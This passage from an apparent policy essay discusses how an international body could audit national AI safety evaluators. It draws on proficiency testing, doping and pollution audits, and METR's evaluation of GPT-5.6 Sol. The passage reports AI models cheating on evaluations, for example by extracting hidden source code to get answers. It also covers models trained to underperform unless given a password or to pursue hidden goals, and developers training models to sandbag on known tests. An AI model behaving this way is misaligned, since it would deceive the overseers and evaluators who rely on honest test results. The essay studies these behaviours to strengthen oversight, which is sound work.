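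Some of the smaller gaps come from how Singapore counted unfinished runs. Its agents hit the step limit before finishing 17 runs of Korea's scenarios, and Singapore left these runs out of its percentages. Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted its unfinished runs as failures, its scores on those scenarios would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent. The gap for Model A would have disappeared, and the gap for Model B would have shrunk from 4.7 points to 1.7. An examiner should settle in advance how to count unfinished runs, because an institute with a tight step limit could otherwise improve its apparent results by discarding its hardest cases.

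The simulated users also behaved unpredictably, which interfered with the measurement. When the agent in one flight-booking run couldn't find the confirmation and asked the user for it, the language model playing the user invented a confirmation number and two flights. Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when the scenarios are the same.

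These results would make it difficult to choose a standard deviation for a proficiency test. The two January scores for the best model have a standard deviation of 22 points. If an organiser used that figure, with Singapore's 39 per cent as the reference, an institute that reported no successes would get a z-score of −1.8, which counts as satisfactory. Because the spread reflects poor coordination, the organiser would do better to base the standard deviation on the size of error that could change a decision about a release.

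### From a joint study to an examination

The institutes said they were not examining anyone. Seah and colleagues write that test results were not the primary focus of the agent exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) warned readers not to take the language exercise's results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. Several members were new to this work, and they would probably have shared less of their code if a bad score could have embarrassed them.

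To use such an exercise to examine the institutes, the auditor would first have to send each one a model under a code name, with tasks that no participant had seen. A public benchmark on a well-known model is unsuitable, because an institute can look up others' scores and adjust its settings until it matches them. In July 2026, NIST began testing models on hidden datasets with common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme is only a partial precedent because it grades models rather than testers, but an auditor could keep its tasks hidden in a similar way.

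The auditor would also have to set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, which is roughly what an institute gets before a real release. It should be careful about fixing anything else. If it gave every institute the same step limit and token budget, Norland would have a generous limit during the examination and return to its own low one afterwards. The auditor learns more if each institute uses its normal limits and reports them.

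Participants would not be allowed to consult one another before the deadline, whereas the pilot teams met every week and found the fault in Singapore's set-up that way. Under ISO/IEC 17043, organisers are expected to guard against collusion, and an AI auditor would have to do so among institutes that cooperate closely and sometimes use the same software. After the deadline, the teams could share their logs and debug together as before, so they could keep the main benefit of the joint exercises.

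Publishing the scores would be the most contentious step. Organisers of proficiency tests normally keep laboratories' identities confidential by giving each a code number that only it can recognise in the report. But other governments would use these scores to decide whether to accept a country's verdicts, so confidential grades would be of little use to them. The auditor could publish the grades and the general type of fault while withholding the tasks. It might also allow one practice round with unpublished results, since the first examination will probably expose as many faults in the auditor's work as in the institutes'.

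The auditor should grade the verdicts as well as the scores. An institute could measure a model's success rate accurately and still write a conclusion that the result doesn't support. If the auditor sent out six models over several rounds, three above the danger threshold and three below, it could count how many dangerous models each institute had cleared. The models below the threshold are necessary because an institute that calls every model dangerous would otherwise get full marks.

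### The trouble with an average

A chemist who adds a weighed amount of lead to pure water knows how much lead a laboratory should find. When nobody knows the true amount, organisers of laboratory comparisons often use the average or median of the participants' results instead. This works if the laboratories' errors fall on both sides of the true amount and roughly cancel out. Errors in AI testing don't cancel out, because most of the usual faults lower the score.

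Suppose five institutes report that a model solved 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 per cent of the tasks. Measured against their average of 14, with a standard deviation of 5 points, all five get excellent scores. But if good elicitation would have given 30 per cent, their true scores run from −3.6 to −2.8, so four have failed and the fifth is questionable. Scoring against the average misses this, as would scoring against the median, which is also 14.

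Using the average as the reference can also penalise the best team. In the pilot, the three SQuAD2.0 results averaged 77.8. With a standard deviation of 2 points, Singapore would have scored −0.2, which is nearly perfect. The American team, which had put in the most effort and got the most out of the model, would have scored +2.4, slightly further from the reference than the British team's −2.3.

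Shared tools make a common error more likely. In the hacking part of the third exercise, agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI says these tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the success rates. Institutes that use the same faulty machines will get similarly low scores, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the scores are accurate. NAAIMES has only ten members, too few for a couple of unusually good teams to raise the average to the correct level.

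The auditor could instead use the best verified performance as the reference. Combining the successes of all ten institutes would set too high a standard, because together they would have made ten times as many attempts as any one of them. A fairer reference would be the score of one or two strong teams that had the same number of attempts as each participant and more time to improve the set-up.

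### Models with a known ability

An auditor could also build a test model whose abilities it already knows. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Someone with the password can measure what the model can do and compare that with what testers without the password get it to do. The researchers could often recover the hidden ability with a small amount of extra training on good answers.

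A competent institute could fail this test. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders train those models further, so the institute's engineers may never have practised the method that works. A locked model also underperforms because somebody trained it to, whereas Norland's model failed for lack of steps and readable output. An institute could be good at fixing one of these problems and poor at fixing the other.

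For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran something close to a blind examination of testing teams. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only send the model inputs and read its replies, while the others could also study its weights and training data. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access mattered, but an auditor should avoid comparing institutes that had different access. The exercise also tested whether teams could find a hidden motive, which is a different skill from measuring how well a model hacks.

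For a test of capability, an auditor might train an ordinary open-weight model to use an invented network protocol that appears nowhere else. It could then measure the skill thoroughly and send the model out under a code name. The skill would be useless to criminals, which matters if ten governments receive copies. Institutes couldn't look up the answer, and the tasks couldn't have appeared in the model's earlier training. The auditor's figure would still be a lower bound, since its own engineers might not elicit the model's full skill.

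The reference model would also have to be recent. In the third exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, because the models of the time stopped improving before they had used 1 million. An institute that set a low token limit would therefore have passed a proficiency test based on those models. The newer models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the same institute would badly underestimate them. The auditor would need a new reference model perhaps every six months and would have to retire each one after use, because participants would talk about it.

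### Blind samples and the Moscow laboratory

Institutes that know they are being tested will put their best people on the task. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone had American clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from ordinary patients. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing barbiturates ranged from 11 to 94 per cent. The researchers concluded that laboratories apparently took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

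The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) uses two kinds of hidden sample to check the laboratories it accredits. With a blind sample, the laboratory knows that WADA is testing it but doesn't know what the sample contains, so the result can show whether the staff are able to find a drug. A double-blind sample looks like any athlete's urine, so the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested, and the result can show whether the staff look for drugs as carefully in routine work.

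Neither kind exposed what the accredited laboratory in Moscow was doing. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, described the method in 2016. When the laboratory found drugs in athletes' samples, it passed the positive results to the sports ministry, where a deputy minister decided which athletes to "save". The laboratory then recorded negative results for those athletes in WADA's database. McLaren counted at least 312 positive results that it withheld this way between 2012 and 2015.

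In 2013 WADA threatened to suspend the laboratory over the reliability of its results, but the laboratory promised to improve its quality management and kept its accreditation through the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA suspended it only in November 2015, after whistleblowers went to a German broadcaster and an independent commission investigated. The commission found that the laboratory's director had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before a WADA inspection.

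This fraud depended on the laboratory finding the drugs first, so better chemistry wouldn't have stopped it. Hidden samples were also a poor way to catch it, because the ministry protected particular athletes, mostly Russians with medal prospects, and let many other positive results stand. It had no reason to hide a positive result in a sample that came from none of these athletes, so the laboratory could presumably have reported WADA's samples honestly while falsifying others in the same week.

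Sudmark, whose institute also gave in to a deputy minister, would do just as well in a proficiency test, because its engineers are excellent and the ministry has no stake in the auditor's reference model. Norland would fail badly. If good elicitation gives 48 per cent, Norland reports 12 and the standard deviation is 5 points, Norland's score is −7.2. Proficiency tests are therefore much better at finding incompetent testers than dishonest ones.

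A double-blind test of Sudmark would need a model that its government wanted to protect. The auditor could send a decoy that appeared to be the next release from the country's most valuable company, with a known ability above the danger threshold, and see what verdict the institute gave. But the institute gets its models directly from that company, so the company would have to submit the decoy and help the auditor deceive its own government, even though the test could end lenient verdicts on its future models.

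## Detecting lenient verdicts and capture

Because a decoy is hard to arrange, the auditor will mostly have to look for leniency in verdicts that national evaluators have already given on real models. A skilled team can reach a lenient verdict without reporting a false number, because testing involves dozens of judgement calls and the team can make each one in the developer's favour.

### Where judgement enters a verdict

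A team that wants a model to look harmless can choose hacking tasks too hard for any current model, or attack the safeguards only with tricks that the developer blocked a year ago. It can also set the danger threshold very high. If only a complete break-in on a well-defended network counts, a model that completes nine-tenths of the attack is still below the threshold.

After the test, the team can discount bad results. Suppose Sudmark, the invented country whose institute hid its better run, had used that run. The model solved 27 of 50 tasks, and the threshold for classing it as dangerous is 20, or 40 per cent. The team finds that the model exploited a flaw in the simulated network to solve four of the tasks, and counts those as failures, which leaves 23 solved. It then drops six more solved tasks because their passwords were unrealistically weak. The model has now solved 17 of 44 tasks,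 or 39 per cent, just below the threshold. The team can defend each decision, but it never looked for flaws in the tasks that the model failed, and it stopped making corrections once the score was low enough.

A team may also find a fault and accept the developer's promise to fix it. Even if the promise is sincere, the verdict then covers a version of the model that nobody has tested. The team should give one verdict on the model it tested and another after testing the fixed version.

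A verdict's wording can also make it lenient. "We found no evidence that the model can take over a corporate network" and "The model was still improving when we ran out of time" can describe the same test, but a minister will read the first as clearance.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

One decision about cheating can change an evaluation's result more than twentyfold. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 (METR 2026), used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task that the model completes half the time.

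GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
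| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. A lenient evaluator could have published only the 11.3 hours and truthfully said it had followed its standing rule. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement.

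METR still reached a verdict. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a test fails, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested. The trend is also least useful for detecting a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is one purpose of a danger test.

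METR found some reassurance in the cheating. OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by the model, so METR thought OpenAI would probably detect worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning is plausible if an evaluator applies both parts, but a lenient evaluator could treat detected misbehaviour as reassuring in one model and the absence of misbehaviour as reassuring in another.

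OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as they did for METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, and writes that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An auditor with a national evaluator's drafts could check whether such a review had changed the evaluator's conclusions.

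### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make lenient auditors stricter comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their emissions.

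Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors often can't have made all the measurements they reported.

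In 2009 the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
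- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors, judged by these rechecks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. The legal limit for suspended particles in the smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of these plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

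The bunching alone would not have proved that the auditors were lying. A plant that wants to save money will clean its smoke just enough to stay legal, and a captured regulator might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. In both cases the true readings would have bunched below the limit too, but the rechecks showed that they didn't. The auditors had also reported narrow passes for some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading.

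Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent but didn't end them, since 39 per cent of the particle readings were still in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain that difference.

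Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

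Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some weaker, nonrandomized evidence. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recheck at one of the plants they had audited.

### What would work on a government

A country usually has one national evaluator, and an international auditor can't replace it with a randomly chosen one or pay its staff. The closest alternative would be to have a second institute, chosen at random from another country and paid from a common fund, test the same model. The home government couldn't promote or dismiss those testers, but it would have to let foreigners see an unreleased model, which some governments would refuse.

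Random rechecks are easier to adapt to AI evaluations, but each rerun may take a month, so rechecking a fifth of an institute's evaluations would be ambitious. Instead of paying for accuracy, the auditor could publish how far each institute's scores were from the rerun scores and make certification depend on that record.

Rechecks alone would probably achieve less than the full set of reforms did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues point out that rechecks give auditors little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins them work. A government institute doesn't compete for clients, but its director may still please a minister by clearing the country's leading company.

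Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A British developer that gets an accurate but unfavourable report from AISI has less reason to change anything, because AISI can't stop a release.

### The 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator

Outside reviewers of governments have rarely repeated the work they were reviewing. In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days in Japan assessing its nuclear safety agency, NISA, for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They read documents and NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials and watched an inspection at a power plant. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes this kind of review as "neither an inspection nor an audit". Japan had requested the review and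 chosen its scope, which left out radiation protection.

The team noticed that NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and was attached to that ministry's energy agency. The team still judged NISA to be "effectively independent" from the agency, and suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly. It also noted that the minister was legally bound to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted. Its priority recommendations concerned matters such as staff planning, human error and the division of work between NISA and a separate safety commission, and did not mention earthquakes or tsunamis.

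In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported the following year that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. It found that NISA had come to serve the industry, and called the accident man-made. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its study of the accident, notes that the 2007 team had commended Japan for updating its nuclear safety framework.

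NISA therefore already had the warning when the reviewers visited. To find it, they would have had to pick one danger at one plant and trace how NISA had handled it. They had six days and a broad brief, so they may not have had time, and few people outside Japan were asking about tsunamis then. But an international AI auditor that spent its visit on organisation charts and general procedures could miss a buried hacking result in the same way.

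The 2007 team did warn Japan about weak inspections, but Japan never acted, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator quoted in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). In January 2016, another IAEA team found that inspections were reactive and inflexible and that inspectors lacked free access to plants, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. By then Japan had replaced NISA with a new regulator, which the IAEA credited with independence and transparency. The new regulator decided to give its inspectors more freedom, nine years after the first warning. A reviewer who can only make recommendations may have to wait that long for a country to act, so an AI auditor should be able to suspend a certificate when a country ignores a serious finding.

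### The 737 MAX and America's ICAO rating

ICAO's aviation audits are tougher than the 2007 review of Japan. ICAO audited the United States that same year and gave it a score of about 91 per cent, well above the world average. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

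A US House committee and an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Key FAA officials didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents who did this delegated work said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA also accepted a promise to fix a known fault. After the first crash, it estimated that the 737 MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

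ICAO's score may have been accurate for the system as a whole, because American airlines had an excellent safety record at the time. But its auditors had visited a decade before the certification, and even a recent audit could easily have missed MCAS because audits sample only a few cases. A good average is weak evidence about a particular decision when the country's largest manufacturer is in a hurry for it.

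### Signs of leniency and their innocent explanations

These cases suggest several signs that an auditor could look for in a national evaluator's work. Each also has an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs a way to tell the two apart:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch just below danger thresholds | Several similar models really are at that level, or developers aim for it | Rerun some tests and see whether the new scores bunch too |
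| Domestic models get milder treatment | They are safer, or their developers gave better access | Have outsiders judge doubtful runs without the developer's name |
| The verdict doesn't follow from the logs | The institute used other evidence, perhaps secret | Ask to see that evidence |
| Drafts become milder after the developer comments | The developer corrected real mistakes | Ask for the evidence behind each change |
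| Staff report pressure | The dispute was about science, or the person has a grievance | Look for messages and other witnesses |
| Later incidents exceed forecasts | Attackers invented methods after the test | Check which methods the testers could have used |

The biggest difficulty with the first two signs is that a country tests so few models. Suppose honest scores would fall in the band just below the threshold one time in five. The chance that four or more of six independent scores would do so is

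15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

Four out of six would therefore be suspicious, but three or more would happen by chance about 10 per cent of the time. The auditor would also have to guess the one-in-five figure, because it wouldn't have hundreds of rechecked factories to estimate it from. Successive models from the same company also resemble one another, so their scores aren't independent.

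Comparing domestic with foreign models is no easier. Suppose an institute tests five domestic and five foreign models, and clears all the domestic ones but only two of the foreign ones. There are 120 ways to choose which seven of the ten models it clears, and ten of these include all five domestic models, so this record would come up by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the institute had tested ten of each and cleared ten domestic and four foreign models, the figure would be about 0.5 per cent, but a country with one leading developer might need years to collect that many verdicts.

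The auditor can get more data by counting smaller decisions, such as whether to discard a run or give the model another attempt. Suppose an institute decided 40 doubtful cases about domestic models and 40 about foreign ones, and favoured the developer in 30 of the domestic cases and 18 of the foreign ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 50. Cases that come from the same software fault should count as one, which will widen the interval. To find out whether the domestic cases deserved milder treatment, the auditor could have outside specialists who don't answer to the government decide all 80 with the names removed, though they might recognise some models by their style.

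To compare a verdict with its evidence, the auditor could give two readers the protocol and logs and have each write a conclusion before seeing the institute's. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol would look odd beside the readers' conclusions because it relied on evidence outside the test, but METR explained this. The auditor should worry more about a mismatch that the institute didn't mention.

The auditor has to read each change between drafts, because simply counting them would be misleading. A developer will point out the mistakes that make its model look dangerous and has little reason to mention the others, so even honest corrections tend to make a report milder. If the developer showed that a scoring program had counted failures as successes, the institute was right to lower the score. If the only recorded reason for a change is that the developer found a sentence "too strong", the institute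 should have kept the sentence.

Staff can reveal things that were never recorded, as the whistleblowers at the Moscow doping laboratory did. They need a way to contact the auditor without going through their institute or its ministry, and legal protection when they use it. The auditor could also survey staff at every institute anonymously each year, as Boeing does. But if only five people worked on a verdict, their director can probably guess who complained, so a year without complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

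The auditor could also have each institute attach probabilities to its verdicts, then compare those probabilities with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An institute that gives outsiders a 5 per cent chance of breaking a model's safeguards within a month scores 0.90 if they succeed. A forecast of 60 per cent would have scored 0.16.

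Checking forecasts of serious incidents would take too long to expose a lenient institute. If the institute puts the risk at 2 per cent for each of ten models when the true figure is 10 per cent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that none causes an incident. Even if 2 per cent is correct, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one incident. The institute should therefore also forecast more frequent events, such as the score that another team will get with the same model six months later.

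An auditor who finds one of these signs should usually investigate further before accusing anyone. Suppose one institute in ten is lenient, and a sign appears at 60 per cent of lenient institutes and 20 per cent of honest ones. An institute that shows the sign has only a 25 per cent chance of being lenient. A second, independent sign of equal strength would raise that to 50 per cent, which is enough to justify an expensive rerun but not to justify withdrawing a certificate.

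### Severity towards foreign models

A national evaluator can also be biased against a foreign rival. The American centre CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models while under instructions to promote American interests abroad. In the first, in September 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", quoted in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

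In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who builds open models without the usual restrictions, called CAISI's report a political hit piece. He objected that it had used private tests that nobody could reproduce, had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, and had looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

His objection about open models is at least partly wrong, since TechRepublic lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among the four American models in the comparison. But models such as Llama and Mistral were missing. Private tests guard against contamination but require outsiders to trust the tester. An international auditor could inspect the tests and settle whether that trust is deserved. The objection about political bias seems fair, because a test for one country's propaganda can't detect another's.

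CAISI's later reports contain findings that an evaluator set on discrediting Chinese models would probably have left out. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, CAISI reported, but never refused to develop attack software when working as an agent.

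Choices that are easy to overlook, such as how to weight subjects, could still tilt the results. When CAISI combined its DeepSeek V4 Pro scores, it gave five subjects equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. The model scored 46 per cent on the abstract reasoning test, against 63 for Claude Opus 4.6, but beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but an auditor should check how much the reported eight-month lag changes under other reasonable weights.

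In July 2026 CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together with Britain's AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Other early comparisons were more favorable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer had published. The governments tested only hacking, so both results can be right.

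The verdict is less likely to be deliberately harsh because a second country signed it, although AISI is hardly neutral while it depends on American companies for access. The two governments also published within a week of the model's release and called their results preliminary. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single public test. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on that test, while CAISI had scored it at 21 in its own report that month, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

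"Severity" also needs a clearer meaning, because a low hacking score may put customers off a Chinese model but also makes the model look less dangerous. CAISI's limit of 1 million tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking tasks could therefore have been both unfair to the developer and lenient about the risk. The joint test of Kimi K3 allowed 100 million tokens, which makes its result more convincing on both counts.

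The most useful comparison would be with CAISI's treatment of American models. The centre published its July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the same summer that officials told it to stop publishing model assessments. To find a double standard, an auditor would also need the unpublished assessments of American models, including their token limits, discarded runs and drafts.

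## What the international auditor may see

The American government would probably refuse to hand over those unpublished assessments, partly for good reasons. The assessments may describe unreleased models, attacks that still work, or what intelligence services know about foreign hackers. But an auditor that can't see such material can't read the logs or rerun the tests, so it has to trust the evaluator on most of the important points.

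### Why the 2023 proposal keeps auditors out of the companies

Trager and colleagues left testing to states partly because of this problem. They expect that anyone who checks an advanced model thoroughly will need to know how the company developed it. International staff with that access would learn algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings, whether through their work or by accident. Their organisation would also store files that a spy could copy on site or steal over a network. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each government oversee its own companies, and they describe the national agencies as a "firewall" between the companies and international officials.

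The argument is strongest for secrets that a person can remember. A company can watch for anyone copying a model's weights, which are huge files, but an inspector who learns a trick that makes training ten times cheaper can take that knowledge home without copying anything.

The firewall would also protect a lenient evaluator. Sudmark, the invented country whose institute filed its higher score under "exploratory", could refuse to open that folder, citing company secrets, and the auditor could not tell whether that was the real reason.

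Even with the firewall, the auditor would learn some secrets in the course of writing standards. Suppose it requires tests of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. When companies find a more efficient training method, that threshold should fall, and somebody has to tell the auditor by how much. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate efficiency from the computing a model used and the scores it got, without learning the method. They also suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason. Other members would then wonder whether the state had proposed the standard for its own benefit.

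### What is sensitive, and what redaction leaves

Different parts of an audit need different secrets, and a redacted version is often good enough:

| Material | Why its owner protects it | Audit work that needs it | What a redacted version still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without safeguards | Studying the model's internals; training it further to draw out hidden skills | Sending inputs and reading replies, which is enough for many reruns |
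| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | Checking whether the developer trained the model on the test | One inspector reads the files and reports only yes or no |
| Test items on weapons or hacking | Criminals could use them, and developers could train on them | Rerunning tests; judging whether the tasks were too hard | Checking the number and type of tasks and how the institute validated them |
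| Classified threat information | It can expose an intelligence source | Judging whether the danger threshold makes sense | Checking that the institute set the threshold before the test and kept to it |
| Unpatched faults in software or safeguards | Attackers could use them before anyone fixes them | Confirming that an attack worked; reading hacking logs | Counting successes now and reading the details after the fix |

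Ways around a model's safeguards belong in the last row. ISED suggests that evaluators could send these securely to the developer and to government bodies, such as the members of the international evaluation network, and give the public only a high-level description. An international auditor would need the same standing as those members to receive them. China isn't in the network, so the first dispute over access would probably be about a Chinese inspector on the auditor's staff.

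The models and machines used in testing are also sensitive. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A visitor who could query such a model might get help with a weapon. Britain's institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its agents acted against real people in July. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after a first round of security changes. An institute that has just tightened its security will be reluctant to give foreign auditors accounts on its machines.

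The usefulness of a redacted log depends on what the censor leaves in. Suppose Norland, the invented country whose software cut off long outputs, blacks out every command and output in its hacking logs but leaves the length of each one. If hundreds of outputs are exactly 2,000 characters long and none is longer, the auditor can find the fault without reading any attack code. But it couldn't tell from the same log whether the model refused, cheated or gave a correct answer that the scoring program rejected, so somebody independent still has to read a sample of the full logs.

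Governments can also keep too much secret. The American testing framework is confidential, including its definition of a covered model and its criteria for judging models. The Homeland Security News Wire opinion piece *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details could help attackers but argues that narrow restrictions would be enough to protect them. That seems right for definitions and criteria. It may make sense to hide an exact threshold from developers, who could aim just below it, but not from an auditor.

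### Letting inspectors in

The simplest solution is to let the inspectors view secret material where it is kept. For audits of companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. This group reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

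In a national audit, four inspectors might read complete logs at the institute, on the institute's own machines. They would leave with a finding and a set of notes, after the host had checked the notes for secrets. The host could misuse this check to remove embarrassing evidence, so the agreement should let it black out details but not change a finding. The agreement should also let the inspectors report when a deletion weakened their evidence.

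A smaller team is less likely to leak. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent for a team of twelve and 4 per cent for a team of four. But a team of four may not include an elicitation engineer, a biologist, a cybersecurity expert and a statistician who can also read the local language.

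Inspectors would need security clearance, which governments normally grant only for their own secrets. A team of several nationalities is harder for one government to steer, but each nationality adds a government that might want the information. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see, so clearance alone might not be enough and some countries would have to change their law. A host should be able to reject a few inspectors from a list, but not as many as it likes, because it could then in effect pick its own inspectors. The auditor would choose at random from the rest.

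The auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by asking only for query access, which lets it send inputs to the model and read the replies without access to the weights. That would be enough to rerun Norland's fifty tasks with working software and more steps. It wouldn't let the auditor train the model further or study its internals. In Anthropic's exercise with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, only the team limited to query access failed to find the goal.

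The developer could also read the auditor's questions as they arrived. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the test tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. The auditor would then have to replace the tasks after each use or find a way to keep them hidden.

Disclosure can also come in tiers. ISED's three audiences are the public, trusted bodies and developers, but an international auditor would need divisions inside its own organisation too:

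- Inspectors on site read everything relevant to the finding.
- Headquarters gets the finding, the scores and the reasons, without dangerous details.
- Member governments get the grade and the general type of fault.
- The public gets a summary that also lists what the host refused to show.

A government that receives only a grade will want to know why it should believe the grade, particularly if it is about to lose trade because of it. It might therefore nominate someone with security clearance to read the full finding at the auditor's premises.

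### Logs that nobody can quietly change

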